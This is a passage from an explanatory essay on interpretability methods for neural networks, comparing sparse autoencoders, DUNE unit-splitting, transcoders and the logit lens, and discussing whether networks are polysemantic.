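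The reconstruction can also be poor. When an eye and a wheel appear together, each gets a reading of only 0.5, as before, so the reconstruction is (0.25, 0.433) instead of (0.5, 0.866). Some newer autoencoders keep a fixed number of the largest readings and discard the rest. If this one kept only the largest, adding a fourth item with the pattern (0.5, 0.866) would let it reconstruct all four cases exactly. But that item would stand for "an eye and a wheel", which isn't one of the layer's three features. The items therefore depend on the size of the dictionary and the penalty as well as on the network.

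The method also assumes that features combine by addition. *From superposition to sparse codes* (2025) gives a supporting example, in which a network's representation of an image with an elephant and a pink ball is approximately the sum of its representations of the elephant and the ball.

### Results on vision networks

InceptionV1, the network in which Olah and colleagues traced the car detector, has early-layer units that detect curves, but the set had gaps. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) reports that sparse autoencoders found additional curve detectors that filled some of these gaps, and also split some polysemantic units into features that were easier to name. The curve result is persuasive because the known detectors gave researchers a reason to expect the missing ones, but a curve is much simpler than an eye or a mouth.

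*DUNE* (Bağcı, Schiele and colleagues, 2026) compared several types of autoencoder on the last layer of a DINOv2 model. Each autoencoder's dictionary had 6,144 items, eight times the layer's 768 units. The researchers replaced the layer's activations with each autoencoder's reconstruction and measured how well the model could still classify ImageNet photographs. For the description score, a program chose one concept for each item and used it to predict the item's activations on new images. The score is the average correlation between predicted and actual activations, multiplied by 100. The last column shows how similar the dictionaries were across training runs with different random starting weights.

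| What represents the layer | Accuracy | Variation reproduced | Description score | Similarity between runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original units | 84.3% | 100% | 10.5 | – |
| Standard autoencoder | 77.6% | 47.8% | 10.8 | 13.3% |
| JumpReLU, which drops readings below a learned threshold | 84.3% | 99.97% | 8.1 | 13.4% |
| TopK, which keeps a fixed number of readings | 82.2% | 88.6% | 26.7 | 81.2% |
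| Matching pursuit, which picks items one by one | 82.9% | 90.3% | 31.8 | 78.1% |
| Archetypal, designed for stability | 81.3% | 84.8% | 33.0 | 86.9% |

The best autoencoders tripled the description score while lowering accuracy by 1.4 to 3 percentage points, so some of the meaning missing from single units does seem to be present in combinations. But a score of 33 is a correlation of only 0.33, so a single concept still predicts an item's activations poorly. The JumpReLU version reproduced the activations almost perfectly, yet its items were harder to describe than the original units, which shows that accurate reconstruction is not evidence that the items mean anything.

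These scores don't show how many items represent eyes or mouths. In another test, Bağcı and colleagues asked three AI models which of two items had the more coherent set of images. They told the models to accept a shared object category, object part, colour or texture equally, so a dictionary could score well without any items that represent parts.

### Random networks, changing dictionaries and curved features

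Sparse autoencoders can produce seemingly meaningful items even when a network has learned nothing. In experiments from 2025, autoencoders trained on transformers with random weights got scores similar to those for trained transformers, possibly because the text already consists of sparse, overlapping features, which random layers pass on. Some items from trained networks clearly reflect learned computation, but the usual average scores can't separate them from the rest.

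Dictionaries also change between runs. For the standard autoencoder in the table, the similarity between runs was only 13.3%, although every run used the same model and images. An "eye" item that appears in one run but not in the next is hard to treat as a fact about the network.

*Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) suggests that this can happen because many features are curves or surfaces (called manifolds) rather than single directions. Suppose a layer represents the direction in which a head is facing as a point on a circle. Two numbers, the sine and cosine of the angle, describe every point. An autoencoder that uses one item at a time might instead learn eight items, one for every 45 degrees. Halfway between two items, its best reconstruction would have an error equal to 38% of the activation's length. Another run could learn eight items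 at different angles and reconstruct the activations equally well. Someone who examined the items one by one would find detectors for heads turned slightly left or far left and might never notice the circle.

Bhalla and colleagues found such shapes in a middle layer of the language model Llama 3.1 8B for concepts including days, colours, ages and temperatures. When they moved the activations gradually from the average for Wednesday to the average for Thursday, the model's predictions also changed gradually, so the shapes affect what the model does.

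They then trained five types of sparse autoencoder on the layer. An efficient dictionary would use about as many items for each shape as the shape has dimensions, but all five types needed many more. To represent calendar years, most learned some items that were active for years with the same last digit and others that tracked the decade. The information was still there, spread over many partly redundant items.

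To recombine the pieces, Bhalla and colleagues grouped items by whether they tended to activate together or exclude each other. This recovered the shapes for colours and temperatures without labels, and revealed one for uncertainty in scientific measurements. They call it a workaround because items that respond to several things interfere with the grouping. The experiments covered a language model and artificial data, so we don't know how common curved features are among the parts a vision network represents.

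### Splitting a unit according to what drives it

A sparse autoencoder of this kind uses only one layer's activations. DUNE, which Bağcı and colleagues propose, also uses the previous layer. It assumes that if a unit responds to two unrelated things, a different set of units in the previous layer causes each response.

Suppose a unit computes 2 × whiskers + 1 × fur + 2 × headlamps + 1 × edges, where each name stands for a unit in the previous layer. DUNE first collects the image regions that activate the unit most strongly. For each region, it lists how much each of those earlier units contributed. A cat might give contributions of 2, 1, 0 and 1, and a car 0, 0, 3 and 1. A clustering program then groups similar lists and determines the number of groups from the data, which here is two.

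DUNE replaces the unit with one subunit per group. If an earlier unit clearly contributes more to one group, that group's subunit gets the whole weight. Otherwise, the subunits share the weight equally. The first subunit in the example therefore computes 2 × whiskers + 1 × fur + 0.5 × edges, and the second computes 2 × headlamps + 0.5 × edges.

| Photograph shows | Original unit | First subunit | Second subunit |
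|---|---|---|---|
| A cat | 4 | 3.5 | 0.5 |
| A car | 4 | 0.5 | 3.5 |
| A cat on a car | 7 | 3.5 | 3.5 |

The subunits always add up to the original activation, so the network's answers don't change. On the DINOv2 layer, accuracy stayed at 84.3%. The description score rose to 34.1, slightly above the best autoencoder's, and repeated runs were 91.7% similar. When the three AI models compared DUNE's subunits with items from other methods, they preferred the subunits 67% of the time, against 43% for the original units. They preferred items from an older method, Semi-NMF, 78% of the time, but that method reproduced only 57% of the variation in the activations.

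Preserving the output exactly is weak evidence that the subunits are meaningful, because any division of the weights, even a random one, would do the same. The next layer still receives only the subunits' sum. In the example, that sum is 4 for both a cat and a car, so the next layer needs other units to tell them apart. The subunits explain why the unit became active, but not what later layers do with its output.

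A test on a model that captions photographs gives better evidence. To remove a cake from a caption, Bağcı and colleagues found the subunits that most favoured answering "yes" to whether the image contained a cake, and suppressed them. At several levels of success in removing the chosen object, suppressing subunits kept more of the other objects in the caption than suppressing original units or autoencoder items did. So the subunits can separate objects in a way that affects the model's captions, though the test doesn't cover parts of objects.

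DUNE splits each unit separately, so subunits from different units may represent the same thing. Many subunits are also slightly active for most images. Bağcı and colleagues apply the method to fully connected layers and to convolutional filters that cover a single position, so it doesn't yet handle the three-by-three filters in the tutorial network.

### Dictionaries and tracing across layers

A transcoder learns to imitate a layer by predicting the layer's output from its input with a few active dictionary items, so each item links input to output. In the DINOv2 comparison, the transcoder reproduced 82.2% of the variation, and the model's accuracy fell to 79.7%. The transcoder's description score was 17.2, higher than the original units' score but well below those of the best autoencoders.

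A crosscoder uses one dictionary for several layers and gives each item a separate pattern in each layer. Suppose a wheel produces (−0.5, 0.866) in one layer and (1, 0) in the next. If each layer had its own autoencoder, the wheel would be listed as two items, and a researcher would have to notice that they match. A crosscoder can list the wheel once with both patterns, which addresses part of the entanglement between layers.

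All of these methods interpret the network through a second trained model. *Calibrated concept profiles* (2026) describes three advantages of reading units directly that these methods lose. A direct reading doesn't depend on additional training. It refers to the network's own units, which a researcher can remove to test what they do. Other researchers can also repeat the reading on another network of the same design.

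Bushnaq (2024) estimated in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* that inserting one of the best autoencoders of the time into a language model usually made its predictions as poor as those of a model trained with less than a tenth or a hundredth of the computation. That estimate was for one layer, and following features through a network requires autoencoders in many layers. Inserting autoencoders into DINOv2 seems to do much less damage, but classifying photographs may depend less on the detail that autoencoders lose.

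One solution is to add back whatever the autoencoder misses. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) does this in Gemma-2-2B, a small language model. It inserts an autoencoder after each layer and adds an error term, the original activation minus the reconstruction, so that the model gives exactly the same answers as before. It then compares two versions of an input and estimates how much each item contributed to the change in the model's answer. Even a small change in the text altered the activations of between 10,700 and 31,100 items, far more than anyone could examine by hand.

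The error term can contain much of what needs explaining. When an eye and a wheel appeared together in the small example, the autoencoder reconstructed only half of the activations. The error term would contain the other half, so half of the explanation would be missing even though the network's output would be exact.

Researchers can also trace the original units. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied the hidden units, or neurons, in a transformer's multilayer perceptrons (MLPs). They found that about 100 of these units were enough to control whether a model matched a verb to its subject. When a question required the model to identify a city's state and then name that state's capital, small groups of units represented the intermediate step, and changing those units changed the answer. Arora and colleagues conclude that the original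 units describe these computations as sparsely as autoencoder items do, without the need to train a dictionary.

### Reading middle layers through the output layer

Residual connections allow another way to read several layers together, because every block adds its result to the same running sum. In a technique called the logit lens, researchers take the sum from a middle layer of a transformer and pass it straight to the output layer. Suppose this gives "dog" a score of 1.2 and "cat" a score of 1.0 after the tenth layer, but the final scores are 1.5 and 2.4. The layers after the tenth must have changed the answer from dog to cat.

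The lens doesn't alter the network or approximate any activations, but it shows only what is already in a form the output layer can use. If a middle layer represents an eye in a direction that the output layer doesn't use, the lens doesn't show it, even if later layers use it to recognise a face. The technique also doesn't work directly on the tutorial network, because the convolutional layers produce grids of various sizes and the output layer takes 64 numbers.

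Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, used a lens to examine what single units add to a language model's running sum. One unit in Llama 3.1 8B responded both to John the Ripper, a program that cracks passwords, and to the Gospel writer John. It added "John" in both cases, although it looks polysemantic when judged by its inputs. In the cases they sampled, a unit added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

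This doesn't show that 99% of units are monosemantic, since a unit could add one concept in one text and an unrelated one in another. Shone and Dunlap also moved units' outputs to other layers and found that the outputs kept roughly the same meaning in most of those layers. This makes units in different layers easier to compare, and agrees with earlier evidence that residual connections give the middle layers shared coordinates.

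### Are the networks tangled, or only the readings?

*Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an October 2026 essay by Nick Cammarata, a researcher at Goodfire, argues that it is mostly a mistake to think a network has to be untangled before anyone can understand it, which is the idea behind autoencoders and similar methods. Cammarata helped find the InceptionV1 units that became the best-known examples of polysemanticity and superposition, and he now thinks that he and his colleagues misread them.

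One of those examples was the car detector whose signal appeared to spread over several dog units in the next layer. Cammarata had thought this stored the car feature for later layers to recover. He now reports that no later unit uses that combination, so the car feature wasn't being stored. The other example is the unit that responds to cat faces and the fronts of cars. According to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), a news article, Cammarata now attributes this to a V shape that both share. Olah and colleagues had reported that the unit also responds to cats' legs, which a V shape doesn't obviously explain. DUNE's approach suggests a way to check the V-shape explanation. If the same V detectors drive the unit for cats and for cars, the lists of contributions should form one group instead of two.

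Cammarata also retrained InceptionV1. In the original network, he and his colleagues had found almost no interpretable units in the last layer. After he changed the architecture to help deep layers learn, keeping the size and training data the same, he judged 99% to 100% of that layer's units easily interpretable. He also trained versions that differed in size by a factor of 300. The smaller ones had units for broader categories, such as one unit for many kinds of car, instead of units that combined unrelated things. This seriously challenges the idea that a shortage of units causes polysemanticity, because superposition predicts more unrelated mixtures in smaller networks. The results don't show how many units detect parts, since a unit for one kind of car is easy to interpret but doesn't represent a semantic part.

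Cammarata estimates that about 90% of unit "poles" (the positive or negative side of a unit's activation) in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job. Another 7% have two related jobs, and he doesn't yet understand 2% to 4%. He explains most of the remaining apparent polysemanticity by recursive generalization, in which a unit that responds to one thing gradually comes to respond to related things. One unit first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain the sequence "iy".

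How clean the network looks depends on what counts as one job. Someone who saw only the finished unit might reasonably call "iy" and "do it yourself" unrelated, because their connection is clear only from the unit's history. Cammarata acknowledges that his percentages depend on such choices and on how many weak activations he includes, and he calls the essay a working hypothesis.

A companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), reports more systematic measurements on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a language model that sends each piece of text through only some of its groups of units, called experts. Switching off the weakest 92.2% of the active experts' unit activations raised the model's prediction error by only 2.9%. Most units had one role or one that mattered far more than the others, though some were genuinely polysemantic.

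The researchers also had AI agents write a description of each unit. Another model used the descriptions to judge whether a unit would activate in a passage, and was right 95% of the time. This test may be as easy as the one with the photographs that activated a unit most and least, because the passages that didn't activate the unit were random text. In a harder test, the researchers switched off a unit and replaced its strong activations with ones predicted from its description. This repaired 73% of the repairable damage, which is much better evidence that the descriptions capture what the units do.

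Critics doubt that these findings make networks much easier to understand. According to the news article, Chris Potts of Stanford University considers Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch, and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center says researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of leading models. OpenAI describes the result of ordinary training as "a dense web of connections that no human can easily decipher", which is why its researchers trained models with few connections. It is also hard to blame poor tools for the disorder in the drawing networks that Kumar and colleagues studied, since the hidden pictures stayed disorderly when the researchers tried other coordinates.

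In *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) suggests both sides may be partly right. She expects language models to compress many features into the running sum between layers, where space is scarce, but not into the hidden units that do the computing, because interference there would cause too many errors. If so, researchers could read the hidden units directly but would still need a dictionary or something similar to interpret the running sum.

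Even readable units may be too numerous to follow. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) repeated the test of switching off weak activations on 23 language models, allowing the same 2.9% rise in error. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of units needed for each piece of text fell from 37.9% to 21.5% as models grew, but the number needed rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. A person couldn't trace a prediction through that many units even if each had a short and accurate name. A particular task may depend on far fewer, though, as Arora and colleagues found for verbs.
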